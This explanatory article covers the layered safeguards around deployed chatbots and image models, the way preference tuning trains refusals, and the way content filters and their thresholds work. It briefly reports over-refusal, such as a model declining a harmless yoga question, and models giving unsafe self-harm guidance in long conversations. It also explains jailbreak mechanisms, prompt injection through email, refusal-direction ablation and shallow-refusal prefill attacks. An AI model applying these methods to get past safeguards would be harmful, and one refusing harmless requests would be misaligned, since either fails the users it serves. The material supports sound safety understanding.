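# Content filters, alignment tuning and guardrails in deployed generative AI: what each protects against and where it fails

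## What safety measures surround a deployed generative model?

Safeguards in generative AI are the measures that stop a chatbot, image generator or coding assistant from producing or doing what its provider forbids. One is training the model itself to decline certain requests. Others are separate programs that check text and images on the way in and out, compare outputs with protected works, estimate a user's age or close accounts. Companies use several at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers call this defence-in-depth, or layered defence, and spread safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage.

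A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, video or code by continuing patterns from a very large body of examples. Training stores those patterns in the model's weights, which are numbers (often many billions of them) that normally stay fixed while people use the model. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The user supplies a prompt, such as a question, a file or a picture. The company usually places a system prompt before it, with standing instructions about the product's purpose, its tone and the subjects to avoid.

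The model receives all of this as one run of tokens, along with any web page or email it has to read. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security holes in these systems to this mixing of instructions and data. A similar flaw allows SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt more weight than a sentence in an email, but training only makes this more likely and doesn't guarantee it.

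Checks outside the model are older than chatbots. Forums and comment sections relied on lists of banned words, a simple method that does not distinguish a slur from a dictionary entry about the slur. Moderation classifiers replaced word matching with a score. Google's Perspective API rated how toxic or threatening a comment was likely to seem. Google acknowledges in its guidance for developers that, at launch, the API gave higher toxicity scores to comments that merely mentioned certain identity groups. OpenAI's Moderation API followed in 2022, and in 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model trained to label prompts and answers by category of harm. Filters of this type are called guard models. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, treat the Moderation API and Llama Guard as representative of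 external safeguards and note that both depend on a fixed list of categories and a finite set of labelled examples. More recently, OpenAI added activation probes for its GPT-5.6 models, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). These are small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. Customers who follow Microsoft's *Configure content filters* can still add a word blocklist alongside the neural classifiers.

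### One request, step by step

Services differ in order and detail, but a request to a large chatbot typically goes through something like the following.

The first safety measures apply to the user's account, and they increasingly include an estimate of the user's age. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. Accounts that appear to belong to someone under 18 move automatically to ChatGPT for Teens, announced in August, which reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic roleplay (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI admits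 that the prediction is "not perfect", and an adult moved by mistake can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

Next, an input filter checks the prompt. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for businesses that use OpenAI's models, classifiers rate the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in the text as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the filter blocks anything rated medium or high. Another classifier looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or staging requests to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. If a filter blocks the prompt, the application gets an error instead of an answer.

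The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* reports that when a prompt about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or building highly capable AI is flagged, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 either refuses it or hands it to a less capable model, and tells the user in both cases. The notice came after critics objected to an earlier version that weakened answers about AI research without telling anyone. Anthropic also uses an older tool to check uploaded images, comparing their hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

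The service then puts the system prompt in front of the user's text. Anthropic publishes the core of Claude's system prompt but, as the programmer Simon Willison noticed, not the blocks covering particular tools and features. Willison also noticed that the version for Fable 5.1 had gained a paragraph against giving guidance on making or distributing illegal substances. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company can add instructions during a conversation to steer the reply if a classifier suspects that someone is trying to produce spam or malware.

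The model itself can also decline some requests, a tendency it learns through preference tuning, which is training on judgements of which of two answers is better. Unlike a filter, it can instead give a safe version of what the user requested. Refusals can also vary by account. GPT-6 Astra, for example, refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help for users whom OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

A model working as an agent uses tools such as a browser or a mailbox, so text enters and leaves at more places. Microsoft offers checks at four of them: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. Prompt injections arrive in the tool's response. These are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, that redirect it against its user. Customers can easily get the settings wrong, because a guardrail on an agent replaces the guardrail on the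 underlying model. If the agent's settings leave out tool calls, nothing scans them, however strict the model's own settings are. OpenAI has also added a monitor for Astra that checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops activity that looks unauthorised, whether or not an attacker is involved.

An output filter checks the model's answer, but Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes two limits. When an application streams its answers, users receive each segment as the model completes it, so the filter may cut off a reply whose opening is already on the screen. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error note that the application has to look for. Image services don't deliver partial answers in this way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks on the request before generation, on any text or pictures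 that go into the generator, and on the finished image before the user sees it.

The copyright check also works on the output. Microsoft's version looks for known text, such as song lyrics, recipes and articles, and for code that matches public repositories. It can supply the source and licence for matching code instead of blocking it.

Some steps vary with the user's country. In Italy, for example, Persona may ask for both a selfie and a government identity document. Anthropic enforces a policy on which regions it serves. It also publishes reports under the EU's Digital Services Act on how it moderates the Claude.ai features the law covers.

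Finally, providers review logged use and act against accounts that break their rules. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, because an automated influence campaign can look harmless one message at a time. It may then warn or ban the user. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The total is a poor measure of dangerous use, since Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service or regional policy. The reversals do mean that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts it later decided should have stayed open. When someone uses an OpenAI model through another company's app, OpenAI can block that person by an identifier. It warns the app's operator to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, and it can cut off the whole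 organisation after repeated violations.

### What each measure covers

The table compares the measures. The last column lists only the simplest failure for each, which requires no great skill.

| Measure | What it reads | Main threat | Who runs it | Plainest way to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and age checks | Account details, usage patterns, sometimes an identity document | Minors meeting adult material; banned users coming back | Provider, with an outside verification company | A teenager's habits look like an adult's |
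| Input filter | The prompt and uploaded files | Malicious users | Provider or cloud host; business customers adjust the threshold | The request is in a language the filter handles badly |
| Planted-instruction detector | Documents, web pages, tool responses | Third parties | Cloud host, if the customer switches it on | The customer never switched it on |
| System prompt | Nothing; the model reads it with the rest of the text | Unsuitable answers to ordinary users | Provider or app builder | Other text in the conversation outweighs it |
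| Preference tuning | The whole conversation | Malicious users and accidental harm | Model developer | The wording is unlike anything in the safety training |
| Output filter | The answer, sometimes with the prompt | Harmful output, whatever its cause | Provider or cloud host | Each answer looks harmless alone; or the filter times out |
| Copyright check | The answer, compared with known works | Legal liability | Provider or cloud host | The work is not in the comparison set |
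| Regional rules | The user's country and account | Legal liability | Provider | The service has the wrong country for the user |
| Logging and suspension | Many conversations over time | Repeated or large-scale abuse | Provider's safety staff | The first harm comes before the ban |

Microsoft documents the language gap in the input-filter row. It trained and tested its text filters for the four harm categories on eight languages and says that quality may vary in others.

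### Four threats that need different defences

The nine measures in that table are aimed at different people, and a measure that works against one threat can be useless against another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, for example, has separate entries on jailbreaks, prompt injection and the boundaries for users under 18.

Refusal training, input filters and bans are designed to stop malicious users who try to get round the provider's restrictions. Defences against planted instructions serve a different purpose. For example, Microsoft offers an option called spotlighting for applications that process outside documents. It re-encodes each document so that the model treats its contents as less trustworthy than the user's own words. Spotlighting doesn't affect a request for malware typed straight into the chat, because the request isn't in a document.

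An ordinary user can receive harmful output without attacking the system. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) gives the example of a system that fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. Ramnauth and colleagues describe how this can happen even with a well-instructed support chatbot, when signs of risk build up over several turns and no single message is alarming. A jailbreak detector would not help, because the user is not trying to bypass safeguards, and suspending the account would only cut off the person at risk.

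An attacker who uses planted instructions may never open an account, and NIST notes that the victim is often the user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward private messages to a stranger. A jailbreak detector that checks only the user's prompt passes it, because the request is innocent. The forwarded messages need not contain anything hateful or violent. Microsoft sells a detector for planted instructions, but in the settings of its older portal, only the jailbreak detector is on by default.

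"Prompt injection" can mean an attack by the user or instructions planted in outside material. Microsoft's table of default filters lists jailbreaks as "user prompt injection attack", while NIST calls attacks by the user "direct" prompt injection and attacks through outside material "indirect". A buyer who sees "prompt injection" in a list of active protections could easily believe that it covers instructions planted in incoming email, even if it covers only attacks by the user. Using the term only for planted instructions avoids that mistake.

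Legal liability is a threat to the provider or its business customer, and it can arise even when the user is happy with the answer. A violence filter won't stop a chatbot from reciting a copyrighted love song word for word. Conversely, a check that compares generated code with public repositories may miss newly written malware. Microsoft links this check to copyright protection. Customers may have to keep it running to qualify for the company's Customer Copyright Commitment, which promises protection against copyright claims.

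### How testers describe success and failure

Red-teaming is the use of paid or invited attempts to break a safeguard to help the developer find its weaknesses. People do some of this work by hand, and models that generate attacks do a growing share automatically. NIST cautions that such tests may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find, and that a result applies only to the time of the test because new attacks appear and models change.

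The usual measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of forbidden behaviours that an attacker obtains within a set number of attempts. The rate is nearly meaningless without that number. If each attempt worked 2% of the time, independently of the others, the success rate against the same safeguard would be 2% with one attempt and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, with a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

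The opposite error is the false refusal, where the model declines a harmless request or a filter blocks it. Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, so a provider can always reduce one type of error by allowing more of the other. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

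## How does preference tuning teach a model to refuse, and why does the refusal give way?

A provider can change a filter's threshold without changing the model, but the model's own refusals are harder to adjust because the developer has to train them into its weights. After only its initial training, a model continues whatever text it receives, so it tends to answer a question about breaking into a house. Preference tuning makes a refusal the more likely continuation.

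### From comparisons to a tuned model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, set the pattern for much of what came later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 was trained to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model was trained to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward.

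The usual link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. In Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B for a prompt x is:

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1.5 gives about 82%. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the labellers' actual choices.

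Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn more reward. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective to maximise is:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's answers, and it is zero when the probabilities are the same. The weight β sets how strong the penalty is for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model has never seen and scores inaccurately, or collapse into a few stock answers.

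Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut. The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the solution expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, since only gaps matter there. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, minimising:

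−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The function σ converts any number into a probability. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer, y_w, relative to the rejected one, y_l, and changes the model most on pairs it currently ranks wrongly. To teach refusal, the developer includes pairs in which y_w declines a forbidden request and y_l fulfils it.

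### A worked example

Suppose the starting model refuses a particular forbidden request 20% of the time and complies 80% of the time. A refusal earns a reward of 2.0, compliance earns 0.5, and β is 0.5. The exact solution multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β):

- refusal: 0.2 × exp(2.0/0.5) ≈ 10.92
- compliance: 0.8 × exp(0.5/0.5) ≈ 2.17

Dividing each by their sum gives the tuned model a refusal rate of about 83.4%. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.834¹⁰, or about 84%.

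The numbers are illustrative, and well-tuned models refuse plainly worded requests far more reliably than this, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If the penalty weight is halved to 0.25, the model refuses 99% of the time, yet a hundred independent attempts still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Tuning multiplies the starting probabilities, and a finite reward cannot reduce a positive probability to zero, so the model can still produce an output that tuning has made unlikely. The refusal rate also applies only to one prompt x. A different wording is a different x, with its own starting probabilities and its own reward.

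The penalty contributes to the problem because it pulls the tuned model back towards a starting model that mostly complies. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proposes changing this term to compare the tuned model's answer with the starting model's answer to a safe version of the prompt. In the example, if the starting model answers the safe version harmlessly 90% of the time, the tuned model gives a safe answer more than 99% of the time with the same rewards and the original β. An attacker who tries ten times still has about a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer.

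### Principles, written policies and safe completions

The formulas don't specify who judges the answers. Anthropic had found that its human judges trained the assistant badly by rewarding evasive replies to harmful questions. After one objectionable question, the assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harm with AI feedback based on a "constitution" of about ten written principles. A model trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts, then criticised each answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it, repeating this several times. The researchers trained a fresh model on the final versions. This model produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge used a principle to pick the better answer in each pair. Those choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, trained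 the preference model, which serves as the reward model described above. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues admit they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

A model trained like this never sees the principles and has to infer them from the judge's choices. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on the text of the safety policy itself. OpenAI placed the relevant policy in the system prompt, collected reasoning and answers that referred to it, and then removed the policy from the training examples so that the model learned to recall the rules and reason about them unaided. It then applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had access to the policy. On the published benchmarks, o1 resisted jailbreaks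 better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests.

Even when a model reasons before answering, whether it refuses remains a matter of probability. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models to train six non-reasoning models in this style, then drew eight answers to each harmful prompt. In many of the cases where a single draw had been unsafe, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The unsafe answers were also closer, as measured in the model's internal states, to the answers of the model before safety training. Choosing the answer furthest from that earlier model reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. The trained models were all small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for OpenAI's models.

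OpenAI changed the target of the training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise. In their example, a user asks how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the question was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when a blunter version asked for the same information.

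Safe-completion training judges the output instead. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. A detailed recipe for harm scores 0 on safety, so its reward is 0 however useful it is. A curt refusal may score 1 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, for a reward of 0.2, while a safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.7 gets 0.7. But a borderline answer that scores 0.6 on safety and 0.9 on helpfulness gets 0.54, well above the curt refusal. The safety score therefore has to fall steeply for anything dangerous.

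Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, where the intent is unclear, and by 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. In a controlled pair that differed only in safety training, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe elsewhere, though slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The gain in helpfulness was clearer. Human reviewers rated the controlled models 0.90 and 0.87 on safety, but found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%.

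Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Later work has continued in this direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses.

### Competing goals and gaps in coverage

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an early explanation of why refusals fail, based on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The first cause is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing would conflict with the first two. The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers far fewer of the ciphers, odd formats and languages that a model learns in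 general training, so the model can understand a forbidden request in a form it never learned to refuse.

The evidence for competing objectives is quite direct. One class of attack makes the model open its answer with an agreeable phrase. When Wei and colleagues replaced that phrase with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another class forbids the words models usually use to refuse, and when they reversed those rules, no prompt in the dataset produced forbidden behaviour. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is weaker. Encoded requests got through, but outsiders could not inspect the companies' safety data, so the gap in coverage is inferred from that result. The attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on all 32 prompts drawn from the companies' own red-teaming, though the researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its quality.

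They also predicted that larger models alone would not solve the problem. Later training methods have targeted both causes. Safe-completion training combines helpfulness and safety in one reward, so they are no longer separate objectives at this stage. Deliberative alignment narrows the coverage gap because the model applies its rules to what a request means, however it is written. In an example from OpenAI, o1 decodes a request written in a simple cipher, recognises that it is forbidden and refuses.

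The gap has not closed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the idea by tracing failures to the domains of language that each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation in compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually. A combination can fall outside the safety training even when each technique in it is familiar, so a developer who adds examples of every known technique may still not cover all the combinations.

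### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which would help explain why an agreeable opening phrase matters so much. Two small open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, began more than 96% of their answers to harmful requests with stock refusal phrases. When the researchers forced versions without safety training to start their answers with an apology and a refusal, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, making these versions look almost as safe as the safety-trained ones.

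The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore make the whole answer very unlikely by suppressing only the first token, which leaves the rest as likely as before once that token is in place. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between tuned and untuned models at each position in harmful answers and found most of it at the start. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned Llama model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% when they supplied 40. This weakness also helps explain why a little further training can remove refusal.

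Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write training examples don't naturally begin an answer with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that usually starts with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) later explained this mathematically. Once the opening has set the direction of an answer, the later tokens are predictable and produce only small training updates. The analysis covers both imitation of examples and DPO, so switching between them would not fix the problem.

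Qi and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by writing 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer starts and then turns into a refusal, and training the Llama model on them along with ordinary instructions.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
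| Varied random sampling of answers | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a general benchmark fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the optimised text still worked nearly one time in five, so shallow refusal can't be the only reason refusals fail. These tests also didn't include an attacker who redesigned the attack around the repair, which is a harder test and belongs with the tests of attack-trained models.

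Several groups have since extended safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides preference training into stages. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly unsafe answers are suppressed between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 under standard DPO to 9.0. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the opening of an answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses the model's reasoning and reports a large divergence from the base model throughout answers to safety prompts, but little on general prompts. Divergence shows only that the model has changed, so the attack results are better evidence of safety.

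*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model write an assessment of the request and commit to a decision before it replies. This moves the main effect of training away from the opening words of the refusal. Overwriting the decision still makes the reply safer or less safe, so the decision remains a target for attackers who can access it.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises caution about the general theory. The evidence supports the theory in selected models and settings, but does not establish that safety training changes only style or leaves all deeper processing untouched.

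### One direction inside the model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in the model's internal states. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They averaged these points over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a set of candidate directions, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal.

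The researchers tested this direction on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the models' internal states largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that it could be dangerous. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the direction changed the behaviour. The method requires the ability to alter the model's internals, which users of a hosted chatbot don't have. On a standard set of harmful requests, a permanent version of the erasure succeeded 79.2% of the time on Qwen 7B. On Llama-2 7B, it succeeded 79.9% of the time without the default system prompt but only 22.6% with it.

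Later work has revised the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, forming cones, that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbreak may suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

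*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal and found a different direction for each, but steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between proper refusals and false ones, apparently because the types share a core. Arditi and colleagues' claim that refusal depends on a single direction is therefore wrong if taken literally, but they were largely right that a simple intervention can change refusal as a whole.

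Reasoning models can also represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used an activation probe to track the tendency to refuse as models reasoned. In many poorly aligned models, this tendency stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful prompt, then dropped sharply at the last tokens before the answer. The researchers traced part of the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Training on the examples with the steepest drops, 1.7% of the usual safety data, improved safety about as much as training on all of it.

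*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a related signal partway through answers. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn produces an internal state that separates harmful from harmless text, and the separation becomes clearer as a harmful answer grows longer. So even a model whose refusals are shallow can have a usable signal of harm deep into an answer, but it makes poor use of that signal when choosing the next word as usual.

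### Long conversations

A refusal can also weaken as a conversation grows longer, even without clever wording. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, after what it called "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content, and that it was adjusting their thresholds.

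Tests on other models have since found similar declines. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed simulated conversations for up to 101 turns. The share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to roughly 45% by turn 11. The simulated user's messages later became safer again, but the assistant's replies did not recover to the same degree, which suggests that the earlier exchanges still had an effect. The study does not conclude that accumulated context was the only cause.

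Safeguards can give way within two or three turns. In *TAF-MED* (2026), simulated patients said they intended to treat themselves and then asked follow-up questions. Across 4,000 conversations, unsafe guidance rose from 26.4% of first replies to 63.0% of second replies, then fell to 53.1%. An unsafe reply later appeared in 61.4% of the conversations that began with a safe one. Follow-ups with an educational framing led to far more unsafe guidance than requests about obtaining the drug, which fits the account of competing goals. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical test, found that the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns.

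Refusals may give way partly for reasons that have little to do with safety training. In the formulas above, x is everything the model has read, so each turn creates a new x that includes the model's own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models rely too heavily on those replies and carry their errors forward. Its evidence covers mathematics and general answer quality, so applying the finding to refusals is a reasonable guess. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites research in which models adopted a user's view under sustained pressure, and in which performance on ordinary tasks fell by 39% on average when the instructions arrived over several turns.

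OpenAI responded by retraining the model and changing the system around it. A week after the August statement, the company said it would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models trained with deliberative alignment (OpenAI, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). By late September it was testing a system that switched models message by message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). It released an updated default model on 3 October (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025).

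OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, with that update, the share of replies meeting the company's standard rose from 77% to 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. On a separate set of long, difficult conversations, OpenAI estimated reliability at over 95%. The company wrote the standards and ran the automated tests itself. Clinicians also reviewed replies and found them better than GPT-4o's, but agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on what counted as a good reply.

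Some risks are visible only across several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training on warning signs that build up gradually, along with "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious concerns from one chat to the next for a limited time. In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so the remaining failures could be few or many. The work covers only self-harm and harm to others, though the company said it might later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

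## How do content filters decide what to block?

How well a content filter works depends first on its input. The oldest filters check only strings of characters. Newer ones evaluate the text along with a written policy, or the answer along with the prompt. Activation probes use the model's internal activations instead of text.

### From word lists to written policies

A list of banned words can catch only the words on it. A pattern list describes formats, such as sixteen digits in groups of four, so it can catch a card number that nobody has listed. Both take very little compute, and anyone can see why they blocked something. But they ignore context and miss paraphrases, so they are best used for things with a fixed form.

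A small trained classifier gives the text a score for each type of harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers build classifiers like the Moderation API by collecting thousands of examples, labelling them safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training the classifier on the labels. The classifier learns the rule only from the labelled examples, not from the policy's text, so changing the policy means retraining. Many of these classifiers are encoders, which are fast because they process the whole text at once and return scores instead of words. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own encoder, with 0.3 billion parameters, took 26 milliseconds on a short text, while a guard model with 8 billion parameters took 426 milliseconds on the same chip.

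Guard models usually write their verdict in words. Meta trained the first Llama Guard on about 14,000 examples, and *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, counts 14 categories in Llama Guard 3. A language model has general knowledge that a small classifier lacks, but the developer still sets the categories. *TRACE* (2026) lists five Llama Guard models released up to 2025, none of which supports user-defined categories. Some newer guards do, including Nvidia's NemotronGuard.

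OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the whole policy as input at run time, along with the content to judge. It reasons in writing about how the policy applies to the content, then returns a conclusion. A gaming forum could give it a policy on posts about cheating and revise the wording the next day. OpenAI trained the internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy questions.

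This flexibility reduces accuracy and requires more computing. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model had to classify text correctly under every one of several policies given at once. The larger model did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. The model's written reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy, so it does not reliably show why the model blocked something.

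Reading a policy is slow, so OpenAI first runs small classifiers to find content in sensitive areas, such as biology or self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. The review sometimes runs while the user is already receiving the answer. Even so, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing in some launches before October 2025.

### Thresholds and rare harm

Most trained filters produce a raw score, z, that can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a value between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks anything above its threshold. Three rates describe the result:

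- recall: the share of harmful items that the filter catches
- false-positive rate: the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags
- precision: the share of its flags that are correct

A filter's precision depends heavily on how common harmful exchanges are. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

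- correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false flags: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

Fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. In general, if p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate:

precision = r × p / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

When p is one in 100,000, the false-positive rate matters far more than the recall. Perfect recall would add five correct flags, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 2,500 false ones. If the provider lowers the threshold until the filter catches 99% of harmful exchanges but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, it stops four more harmful exchanges and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones. That could still be the right choice if the four concern nerve agents, but it would be a poor choice for swearing. A provider that banned every user flagged at the original threshold would ban about 50 innocent people for each guilty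 one, assuming one exchange per person.

The same arithmetic explains why benchmark scores look so much better than this. Researchers usually report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter in the example would have an F1 score of about 97% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, but less than 4% on the service's real traffic.

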